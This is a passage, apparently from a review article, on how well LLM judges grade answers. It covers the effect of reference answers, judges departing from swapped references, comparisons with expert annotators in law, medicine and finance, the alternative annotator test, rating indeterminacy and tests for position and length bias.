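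Without a reference answer, four of the five judges did much worse on questions they had answered incorrectly than on those they had answered correctly. Yi 1.5 34B did poorly on both. With a human-written reference, every judge scored at least 0.56 on the questions it had got wrong, while a reference the judge wrote itself helped little on those questions. The margins of error are wide. GPT-4o's is about ±0.14 without a reference, because it got only 61 of the 200 questions wrong.

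The share of correct responses surely differs between the two groups of questions, so the kappas in the left half of the table are not strictly comparable with those in the right half. Comparing columns within one half is safer, because the responses and gold labels stay the same and only the reference changes.

### How the overall figure hides the gap

Without a reference, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.47 over all questions. That figure alone doesn't show that agreement fell to 0.16 on nearly a third of them. It is also higher than the kappa for either group of questions, so it cannot be a simple average of the two.

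This can happen because a judge can raise its overall kappa just by passing more answers to easy questions than to hard ones. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers to easy questions, 80 of them right, and 100 answers to hard questions, 20 of them right. It passes 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, picking at random within each. Kappa is 0 in both groups. Over all 200 answers, though, the judge matches the gold label 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%, so kappa is (68 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.36. The verdicts reflect how hard the questions are, but not which answers to a given question are right.

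When Phi 4 wrote its own references, its overall kappa rose from 0.27 to 0.47, but kappa barely changed within either group of questions. It went from 0.48 to 0.47 on the questions Phi 4 had answered correctly and stayed at 0.03 on the others. Phi 4 probably rejected more responses because it was comparing them with its own wrong answers. Most responses to hard questions are wrong, so rejecting more of them raises overall agreement without making the judge any better at telling right from wrong.

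The gap matters most when people use a judge to compare strong models. Such models all answer the easy questions correctly, so their ranking depends on the hard ones, where the judge is least reliable. Krumdick and colleagues expect the problem to grow as the graded model gets further ahead of the judge in ability.

### A weak judge with a good reference

The first version of *No Free Labels* claimed in its abstract that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed better with people when it had good references than GPT-4o did with AI-written ones. The revised version drops this claim from the abstract but keeps it in the text. The claim clearly holds for responses graded one at a time, where agreement was 0.63 for Qwen with human references and 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own.

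The result holds less well when the judge has to pick the right answer from a pair. In the paper's first version, Qwen scored 0.56 with human references, while GPT-4o scored 0.47 without references and 0.64 with its own. The revision also reports F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of positive verdicts that are correct. On pairs, Qwen's F1 was 0.85 with human references, and GPT-4o's was 0.86 with its own.

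The references help because they are correct, regardless of who wrote them. The first version compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o references that people had confirmed, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. Experts could therefore save time by checking a model's solutions instead of writing their own. However, a judge given its own reference becomes more lenient towards its own wrong answers than towards those of other models.

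The judge still contributes something when it has the reference. In the first version, the best of the programs that chose the answer most similar to the human reference reached a kappa of 0.38, while the worst of the five judges reached 0.50.

The study's human graders used the same references as the judges and were told to grade as if those references were correct. Some of the improvement may therefore come from judges and graders applying the same standard, including any mistakes in it. The experts had checked each finance reference at least twice, so shared mistakes probably account for little of GPT-4o's rise from 0.16 to 0.81.

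Several rows of the dataset released with *No Free Labels* pair a first question with the reference answer to its follow-up. In one row, the question is the value of f(2), where f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. The answer is 0, but the reference ends with "x = 2", the solution to the next part. If the judges received the same mismatched references, the study probably understates how much a correct reference helps.

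### When the judge disagrees with the reference

GPT-4o did not always follow the wrong references. One reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and an IRA, an American retirement account. GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and passed the correct response, although its instructions described the reference as always correct. This was useful here, but a judge that overrules its reference may also do so when the reference is right.

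Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, measured how often this happens with short factual questions. They took questions from four public datasets and replaced each reference answer with a different one. For example, if the original answer to a question about goalkeepers was Gianluigi Buffon, a random swap might replace him with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and a plausible swap with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The judge then graded two responses, one with the original answer and one with the replacement. It was instructed to grade against the reference, so after a swap it should pass the response with the replacement and fail the other.

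A judge that ignored the reference and graded by the facts would score 0% after a swap, and one that rejected every answer would score 50%. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges had their largest drops.

| Judge | Random swap: before | After | Plausible swap: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 84.7% | 69.1% |
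| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Most errors came from judges rejecting a response that matched the new reference. The two scores near 35% show that some judges also often passed the factually correct response, which contradicted that reference.

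Lee and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation that larger models do not escape. Their data support the point about size. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, for example, the 32B model had a larger drop than the 7B model on one dataset. But while the failure was severe in GPT-4o and similar models, GPT-5, the strongest judge tested, lost less than three points on every dataset. The thinking version of Qwen 3, which reasons at length before it answers, also lost far less than the ordinary version.

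Changing the prompt did not fix the problem in GPT-4o. With randomly swapped references on SciQ, a more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the drop from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, though it reduced the drop with plausible swaps. Step-by-step reasoning apparently gave GPT-4o more opportunity to argue against an absurd reference.

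The judges were more likely to reject the reference when they had reason to be confident in their own answer. The drops were larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, and larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. In another test, the researchers chose questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. The drop almost vanished. The researchers conclude that the judges can follow the instructions and fail only when the reference contradicts their own answer.

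That last test is also partly reassuring. On those questions, the original reference also contradicted the judge's answer, but the judge graded about as accurately with it as with a reference that matched its answer. The judges may have had little confidence in their wrong answers, or recognised the right answer when they saw it. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.81 on questions it had got wrong fits this explanation.

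References are therefore likely to work when the judge doesn't know the answer. They are less dependable when the judge is confident of a different answer, for instance because a long-standing fact has changed since its training or because an exam question sets up an imaginary case. A judge that always defers to the reference will repeat any mistake in it, and more than a third of the MT-Bench references were faulty. Users can find many of these conflicts by having the judge answer the question first and asking a person to check the cases where its answer differs from the reference.

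All of this evidence comes from short answers to factual questions, and the replacement references were often absurd. Real references are seldom so obviously wrong, so users would probably see something closer to the smaller drops that followed plausible swaps.

### JudgeBench

JudgeBench, which Tan, Zhuang and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether a judge can choose the correct one of two answers without a reference answer. The questions cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and their answers can be checked objectively. The same model writes both answers in a pair, so style is less likely to reveal the correct one. One part of the set has 350 pairs written by GPT-4o, according to *RTLC* (2026), and another has 270 written by Claude.

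In the first experiments, many strong judges of 2024 did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, according to the review of earlier work in *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025). Krumdick and colleagues report that the judges did badly even when they could refer to their own solutions, which matches the pattern in the finance questions.

Judges have improved since then. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a strong commercial model scored between 61.5% and 86.8% on every benchmark in a group that includes JudgeBench, so it did well above chance on JudgeBench but still misjudged at least one pair in eight. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests newer models on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers and chance is 25%. On a sample of 300 questions, Anthropic's Opus scored 88.5% with extended thinking, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 82.7% without it.

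Judges still struggle to compare two answers from the same model when they have to follow the reasoning. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tested judges on questions that combine text and images. When both answers contained reasoning of similar length, most judges scored between 50% and 70%, and pairs from the same model were harder than pairs from different models. Judges also tended to prefer a wrong answer with well-organised reasoning to a short correct one.

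The same study found that a model's accuracy as a judge rose with its general ability to understand images and text. Small general-purpose Qwen3-VL models beat several models of similar size trained specifically as judges. Training on people's preferences apparently taught those judges what a good answer looks like without improving their ability to check one. *CLM-as-a-Judge* found a similar pattern in a judge that picks an answer without writing any text. Extra training raised its accuracy on JudgeBench by 6 points, but the gap between it and judges that write text was several times larger than any gain from that training.

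### When checking is easier than solving

There is a good argument that a judge need not be able to answer a question to grade answers to it. For example, solving the cubic equation 4x³ − 9x − 14 = 0 takes some work, but a judge that could not solve it can still check the answer x = 2 by putting it into the equation, which gives 32 − 18 − 14 = 0.

The advantage depends on the claim being checked. If the claim is that x = 2 is the only real solution, substitution is no longer enough. The judge must also rule out every other real number, for instance by factoring the left side into (x − 2)(4x² + 8x + 7) and showing that the second factor is never zero for real x. Checking is easy when an answer comes with evidence that a simple procedure can test, but many answers lack such evidence.

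Grading a short factual answer against a reference is one of the easiest cases, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Before the swaps in *Judging Against the Reference*, GPT-5 agreed with the gold labels on 97.6% to 100% of such responses, depending on the dataset. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5 to grade answers against references for 539 factual questions, each rewritten to have a single correct answer. For questions with several correct answers, the judge gets the whole list. Questions that are too vague to answer can't have a reference, so the judge decides whether the model asked for clarification.

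Weaker models can also grade longer answers well when they are given references. Han and colleagues, at Nvidia, had 54 models and three human experts compare 1,994 answers with a reference and award no credit, half credit or full credit. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, and 27 of the models came within a small margin of that level or slightly exceeded it. Mistral NeMo, with 12 billion parameters, reached 0.774, slightly above the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.768. The other half of the models fell short even with the reference, so comparing answers takes skill beyond knowing the correct one.

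Runnable code and formal proofs have an even stronger advantage because a machine can check them. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Neither needs a judge that could have written the program or found the proof. But tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include, and a proof assistant does not check whether the formal statement captures the original question. Proofs in ordinary language lack the advantage of machine checking because a reader has to follow the argument.

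Finding a mistake in a long chain of reasoning remains difficult. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested judges on Hard2Verify, in which the judge must decide whether each step of a solution is correct. Scores are out of 100 and give equal weight to recognising correct steps and catching faulty ones. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, while openly available models ranged from about 50 to 70. The test has only about 200 solutions, so small differences between models mean little.

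A judge that checks each step is more likely to wrongly fault a correct solution when the solution is long. If it wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, it will find fault with 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% of flawless 20-step solutions. A judge that rarely objects avoids this but misses more real mistakes.

On finance questions it had got wrong, GPT-4o without a reference still told right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance. Its kappa on pairs for those questions was 0.28 ± 0.15 in the first version of *No Free Labels*. Checking an answer was therefore a little easier than solving the question, but not by enough to make the judge dependable.

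### Ignorance or difficulty

These results do not establish that a judge grades badly because it lacks the answer, since question difficulty could cause both its wrong answers and its grading errors. The questions a model gets wrong are mostly hard, and responses to hard questions may be harder for anyone to grade.

The effect could be large. Suppose a judge grades 90% of responses correctly on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, whether or not it can answer them. It can answer 90 of 100 easy questions and 30 of 100 hard ones. With one response per question, its grading accuracy is then

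on questions it can answer: (90 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.6) / 120 = 82.5%

on questions it cannot answer: (10 × 0.9 + 70 × 0.6) / 80 = 63.8%

In this example, knowing the answer makes no difference to the grading, even though the gap of nearly 19 points makes it look as if it does. The JudgeBench results don't show which explanation is right either, since a low score on hard pairs fits both. The link between general ability and judging accuracy is similarly inconclusive, because more capable models are better at most things.

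The effect of the references is the strongest evidence that knowledge matters. Giving GPT-4o the correct solution raised its kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on the same responses, so the responses were not simply too difficult to grade. But a reference also sets out the steps, shows how much detail the graders expected and turns the task into a comparison, which might help even a judge that knows the answer. References also raised kappa for all five judges on questions they had answered correctly, though usually by much less.

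The division into questions a judge could and could not answer is also rough, because it relies on a single response from each model. A model that guesses correctly is counted as able to answer the question, and a model that makes one wrong step in an otherwise good answer is counted as unable to.

A better test would compare judges on the same question when one can answer it and the other cannot. In the existing data, GPT-4o answered 109 of the 160 finance questions correctly and Phi 4 answered 83, so on at least 26 questions GPT-4o was right and Phi 4 was wrong. If knowing the answer is what matters, GPT-4o's advantage as a judge should be larger on those questions than on the ones both got right, and it should shrink or reverse where only Phi 4 was right. Researchers could also teach a model the missing facts and have it grade the same answers again.

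## Comparisons with experts in law, medicine, finance and mathematics

A reference answer helps most when a question has one correct answer, but much professional labelling involves questions with no single correct answer. One economist may read a central bank's statement as a hint of higher interest rates while another reads it as neutral, and two dietitians may prefer different advice for the same patient. Studies that compare models with such experts therefore test judgement as well as knowledge, and their gold labels are less reliable.

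### Annotating financial, medical and legal texts

*Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave four models annotation guidelines and had them label texts that experts had already labelled. The texts came from six public datasets, two each from finance, biomedicine and law. GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy, at 67.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 64.9%, Gemini 1.5 Pro at 63.9% and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 56.7%.

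The researchers describe the models as around 35% behind human experts on average. They subtracted each model's accuracy from 100%, so the comparison is with the gold labels, not a person's measured score. A second expert working alone would also miss some of the gold labels. The gap between a model and a typical expert is therefore smaller than 35 points, but the study doesn't show by how much.

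In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 200 texts from each of five of the datasets. They added two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The table shows their accuracy alongside GPT-4o's.

| Dataset | What the annotator decides | Options | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
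| REFinD (finance) | How two names in a financial document are related | 22 | 67.5% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| FOMC (finance) | Whether a sentence points to looser monetary policy, tighter policy or neither | 3 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| CUAD (law) | Which type of clause a contract passage is | 32 | 84.5% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| FoDS (law) | What function a paragraph serves in a legal decision | 7 | 44.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
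| CODA-19 (biomedicine) | Which part of a research abstract a passage belongs to | 5 | 74.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% |

The models sorted contract clauses into 32 types with about 85% accuracy, but they identified the function of a paragraph in a legal decision less than half the time, even though there were only seven functions to choose from. Contract clauses tend to use standard wording, whereas the seven functions depend on how lawyers divide up a judgment.

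The sixth dataset, which only the 2024 study used, comes from doctors' daily notes. The annotator decides whether a planned treatment addresses the patient's main problem directly, indirectly or not at all. Claude 3 Opus, which was not the best model overall, scored highest on this dataset with 71.2%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o and 54.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### What reasoning and discussion added

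Both studies tested standard ways of improving a model's performance. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its average by 0.9 points in the 2024 study and lowered it by 0.4 points in the 2025 study. A majority vote over five answers added 1.8 points in 2024 and 0.7 in 2025. In the 2025 study, step-by-step prompts lowered the average of each of the four ordinary models by at most 1.7 points.

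Tseng and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models offered no statistically significant improvement in most settings. Only two of their 20 comparisons reached significance, and chance alone would produce about one. But a significant improvement was hard to show, because on each dataset the researchers compared the reasoning model with whichever ordinary model had scored best there, using only 200 texts.

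Claude 3.7 Sonnet outscored GPT-4o on all five datasets, by 5.1 points on average. A gap that large across 1,000 texts is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead was 10.5 points in biomedicine but only 2 in each legal dataset. The two models also differ in age and developer, so reasoning may not explain the gap.

The researchers also let three models discuss their labels. The procedure has four steps:

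1. Each model labels the text and gives its reasons.
2. If all three labels match, that label is final.
3. If they differ, each model reads all the labels and reasons and labels the text again, up to two times.
4. If the models still disagree, the majority label wins.

In 2024, discussion among GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better than the average single model but worse than the best one. On the doctors' notes, the discussion sometimes lowered accuracy. The 2025 version, with newer models, did better than both the individual models and a majority vote over their first answers.

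Discussion can only help if at least one model starts with the right label and persuades the others. In the 2025 groups, models that started with the right label did not always persuade the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, but often in the wrong direction. By the last round the models agreed almost perfectly on every dataset, including the legal decisions, where no model working alone had labelled half the texts correctly. Consensus after discussion is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

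### Dietitians, psychologists and lay people

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 requests for advice in each field and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. The experts and GPT-4 judged which answer in each pair was better and explained why. Ten lay people per field also judged the pairs.

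| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and lay people | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4's rate of agreement with the experts was closer to the 50% expected from random choices than to 100%. The experts agreed with each other on only about 75% of pairs, so that rate is a fairer standard for GPT-4 than 100%.

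GPT-4's choices were closer to lay people's than to experts'. The researchers suspect that this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. They report the difference as highly significant, but each field had only 25 pairs. In dietetics, 80% is 20 pairs and 64% is 16, and another set of 25 requests might not reproduce that result. The difference is more credible because it appeared in both fields. The effect of telling GPT-4 to act as an expert is less certain, since four percentage points is a single pair.

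The experts and GPT-4 also judged particular aspects of the answers. On accuracy, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time and with the dietitians 56%. The researchers suggest that conflicting dietary advice in the training data may explain the lower figure. On clarity, agreement with the psychologists fell from 70% to 40% when GPT-4 acted as an expert. Each figure is based on about ten pairs, so the fall is a difference of about three choices.

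The explanations are more informative than the percentages. Dietitians objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates and to advice that left out the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. Psychologists objected to treatments that lacked good evidence. One called an answer harmful because it gave the user a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems, and its explanations mostly repeated details from the request or the answers.

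GPT-4 also tended to judge the more detailed answer clearer, whereas the experts preferred plain, well-organised answers. One psychologist praised a short answer because more information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4 and the experts agreed more when an answer advised the user to see a professional, which both usually counted in its favour.

### A judge's marks against an examining committee's

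The widest gap between the marks given by a model and by experts comes from a Polish law exam. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave three models the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment on a set of facts. To pass, they need 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

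GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small model trained mainly on Polish, each wrote one judgment. The official examining committee marked all three. GPT-4o then marked them using criteria from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis. Each cell gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
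| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic of the decision (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| **Total (100)** | **37 / 88** | **30 / 90** | **8 / 85** |

The committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o passed them comfortably. GPT-4o's marks were too high by 63 points on average, and more than three-quarters of the excess came from legal provisions and factual analysis. The committee and GPT-4o gave similar marks for the language of the two better judgments.

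Subtracting the average bias would not correct these marks. GPT-4.1 would get about 25 points, Claude 27 and Bielik 22, so the wrong model would still rank first. The gap between GPT-4.1 and Bielik would be 3 points, compared with 29 in the committee's marks. GPT-4o gave nearly the same mark to a judgment that looked almost professional and one that the committee compared to a draft outline.

The committee found serious errors in all three judgments. Claude cited articles of law that do not exist. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding. GPT-4.1 discussed a legal problem that the case did not contain. Because the language was polished, the judgments at first seemed sound even to the committee, which noticed the errors only on closer reading.

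GPT-4o did all this even though it had been given the correct legal analysis. In *No Free Labels*, a reference answer sharply improved the same model's grading of finance questions, but the answers to those questions often depended on a single figure. A legal judgment has no such figure, so its grader has to check each citation and follow the argument.

The study covers only three scripts, one case and one judge, the 2024 model GPT-4o. The examiners apparently knew that models had written the judgments, which may have made them stricter. GPT-4o marked no scripts by human candidates, so it might still have recognised a good judgment. But strict marking is unlikely to explain errors this large, since the judgments cited some laws that do not exist.

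### Why models and experts disagree

A model may lack knowledge that the task requires. The multiple-choice part of the Polish exam gives some evidence of this, because the researchers ran it with and without relevant passages of law. On the 50 questions from 2025, the passages raised GPT-4.1's score from 72% to 84% and Bielik's from 64% to 78%. Both models had evidently been missing facts that the passages supplied. Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell from 64% to 54% with the same passages, so providing the law does not guarantee that a model will apply it correctly. Each score comes from a single run, and 10 points is only five questions.

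A model can also misapply the guidelines despite having the relevant knowledge. In REFinD, annotators must say whether a company was formed in a place, has its headquarters there or only operates there. They must respect the order of the two names and choose "no relation" when nothing fits. This takes little financial expertise, yet the best model was wrong on 27% of the texts. Tseng and colleagues suspect that models misread specialised guidelines and that further reasoning then builds on the misreading, but they did not test this by rewriting the guidelines.

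In other cases the guidelines leave out something that experts take for granted. Szymanski and colleagues asked which answer was clearer, but their question did not mention that too much information can harm an anxious patient. The Polish criteria asked for "existing, necessary and applicable laws", so GPT-4o broke a stated rule when it gave Claude 28 points out of 30 despite the invented articles. But Bielik, which scored zero, had cited provisions already in the exam paper without interpreting them, and the criteria did not specify how many marks to deduct for that.

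Experts' unstated practices can include how they use a rating scale. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined expert ratings of news summaries from SummEval. The experts gave the top mark of 5 for consistency in 89% of cases, while most models gave it in only about 30%. Adding four examples with the experts' marks to the prompt brought the models' marks closer to the experts'. The examples contained no information about the news articles the models had to check, so the original gap came at least partly from a difference in how models and experts used the scale.

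If a model lacks knowledge, it needs a reference, or the task needs a more capable model. If it misapplies the guidelines, it needs clearer instructions. If experts rely on unstated practices, the model needs examples or a written description of those practices from the experts. Trying these fixes one at a time on the same texts would show which cause matters most. None of the comparisons with experts did this systematically.

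Language may also have contributed, since models are trained on far less Polish than English, but it probably explains little of the exam result. In a separate test on 101 Polish cases, GPT-4o extracted procedural details such as filing dates and fees with about 97% accuracy. It could read the documents but could not assess the legal argument. The test does not separate general legal reasoning from knowledge of Polish law.

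In mathematics, professional conventions matter less in checking a single step, because the step either follows or does not. Hard2Verify, the step-checking test in the previous section, therefore mostly measures capability. Conventions matter more in grading a whole proof. A proof that omits one case may deserve most of the marks or very few, depending on how important the examiners consider that case, so a grader can find the gap and still give the wrong mark.

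### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

An agreement rate alone does not show whether a model is good enough to replace a person. Agreement of 70% may be poor on a task where experts agree 95% of the time and excellent where they agree 65% of the time. Calderon and colleagues therefore propose the alternative annotator test, which compares the model with each human annotator in turn. The test needs at least three annotators and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 texts.

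Suppose three dietitians, A, B and C, label 100 pieces of advice as safe or unsafe, and a model labels the same pieces. For each piece, the test first checks whether the model or A agrees better with the other two dietitians. It then does the same for B and for C.

With two possible labels, the dietitian set aside wins a piece only when all three dietitians agree and the model gives the other label. The model wins only when its label matches those of the other two dietitians and the label from the one set aside does not. Every other piece is a tie. In this example, the model's label differs from a unanimous panel's on 16 pieces.

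| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian closer to the other two | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Model closer to the other two | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Tie | 80 | 74 | 70 |
| Dietitian's lead, in points | 12 | 6 | 2 |

Every dietitian is ahead of the model, but the test gives the model an allowance, ε, because the model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With ε at 0.2, the model counts as beating a dietitian if the dietitian's lead is significantly smaller than 20 points.

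A t-test measures this by dividing the distance from 20 points by the standard error of the lead:

t = (lead − ε) / standard error

For A, the standard error is 0.043, so t = (0.12 − 0.20) / 0.043 = −1.85. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the model if A's true lead were 20 points, is 0.034. The p-values for B and C are 0.0035 and 0.0007.

Three tests give three chances of a false success, so the method applies a stricter standard than the usual 0.05. With three annotators, the smallest p-value must be below 0.009, the next below 0.018 and the largest below 0.027. The results for C and B pass, but A's does not. The model has therefore beaten two of three dietitians, a winning rate of 0.67. This meets the required minimum of 0.5, so the model may replace a dietitian.

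With the allowance ε set to 0.1, the same labels give the opposite verdict. The p-values rise to 0.68 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.07 for C, and the model beats none of them. The recommended values make it easier to replace an expert than a crowd worker, which suits a user whose main concern is cost but not one for whom mistakes have serious consequences. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that the researcher can justify, including by the consequences of a mistake.

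They tried the test on ten datasets with six models that newer ones have since replaced. In four tasks the results were as follows, without examples in the prompt:

| Task | Human annotators | ε | GPT-4o beat | Gemini 1.5 Pro beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support in chatbot replies to LGBTQ+ teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Comparing chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
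| Frames in articles about climate | 4 trained annotators | 0.15 | 4 | 4 |
| Features of skin lesions in photographs | 6 trained annotators | 0.15 | 0 | 6 |

Results also varied within a task. On the skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed the test on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On the replies to teenagers, every model passed the test for sensitivity, but all of them failed on four of the other nine aspects.

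Most of these successes depended on the allowance. With ε below 0.05, every model failed on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was a set of restaurant reviews, where the annotators were crowd workers guessing how many stars the reviewer had given. This is the study's best evidence that models matched human annotators without a large allowance for cost, but the task required no professional expertise.

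A model can also pass the test for the wrong reason. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed on rating the consistency of news summaries because it gave nearly everything a 5, as the experts did. Across the whole dataset, its ratings correlated with theirs at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

The test cannot show that a model is better than the experts as a group. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model gets a perfect score by always matching the majority. If all three dietitians miss a dangerous interaction between a food and a drug, a model that flags it scores lower than each of them. For claims that a model outperforms people, they recommend independent gold labels and an ε of zero.

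Passing also does not show that the remaining errors are harmless. In the dietitian example, all 16 errors could concern advice for patients with diabetes, and the model would still pass. A study that used the model to compare diabetic patients with others would then have differential error.

Checking an LLM judge still takes expert time. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, calculates how many expert ratings are needed to estimate a judge's agreement with people to a given precision. It also compares seven ways of choosing which items the experts rate, and reports up to 41% better precision than with random selection.

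### When experts legitimately disagree

The alternative annotator test keeps each expert's label but allows only one per expert, which hides cases where an expert would accept more than one. Suppose ten moderators read a comment. Three consider it toxic, three consider it harmless, and four think either label is reasonable. If each must choose one label and those four choose "harmless", the gold label is "harmless" by seven votes to three, even though seven of the ten would accept "toxic".

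A platform might hide any comment that at least half its moderators could reasonably call toxic. If the gold label for such a comment is "harmless", a judge that labels it toxic loses a point and a judge that labels it harmless gains one, even though the platform should hide the comment. If there are many such comments, the platform may choose the wrong judge.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates two reasons why a task may have no single correct label. The task may be ambiguous, because the text gives too little context to know what the speaker meant, or vague, because nobody has properly defined a concept such as "stereotype". Adding more experts will not remove either problem, but more context helps with ambiguity and a better definition helps with vagueness.

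*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* measures how raters' willingness to accept more than one label affects the choice of judge, using online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The dataset does not record which raters would have accepted a second label, so the researchers varied the assumed share of "not toxic" or "hard to say" ratings where the rater would also have accepted "toxic". They then checked how often each of five judges would agree with the human raters on whether to hide a comment.

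| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Choosing the model by its agreement with the majority label leads to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every row, which is the right choice in the first three. In the fourth, its 55% is about a third lower than Mistral Small's 84%. This gap corresponds to the paper's headline figure of 34%.

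Mistral Small's rise from 6% to 100% suggests that it would have hidden almost every comment. It did well in the last rows because the assumption made hiding nearly everything correct, not because it read the comments more carefully. The result shows that the choice of judge can depend on something the gold labels do not record, but not how often the usual method fails in practice.

A later version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, expands the study to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It finds that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than one chosen with ratings that allow several labels. Both this percentage and the earlier one are worst cases.

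The simplest remedy is to ask raters for every label they consider reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option for cases where both "yes" and "no" are defensible. In the earlier version's simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. With fixed options, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the measure of agreement did.

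## Experiments that change the wording, order or author of a text

Experiments can isolate the feature of an answer that misleads a judge. Researchers take answers whose relative quality they know, change one thing that should not affect the verdict, and count how many verdicts change. Comparing a judge's marks with an expert's shows that the two disagree, but not which feature misled the judge.

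### How the tests work

To test a judge for position bias, a researcher shows it the same pair of answers twice, reversing the order the second time. For example, the question might be whether 3.8 or 3.11 is the larger number, with the correct answer, 3.8, shown first and then second. If the judge chooses 3.8 both times, the order didn't change its choice, but if it chooses whichever answer comes first, it has position bias.

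To test for length bias, the researcher pads B with words that add no content, making it, for instance, "As everyone knows, in mathematics 3.11 is greater than 3.8". A judge that then switches from A to B is rewarding length.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, add two precautions. The first deals with chance. They sent every original pair twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on a plain repeat:

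excess = share changed by the cue − share changed by a repeat

On everyday questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts when it received the same pair again. If a cue changed 12% of them, only the extra 3 percentage points would count as bias.

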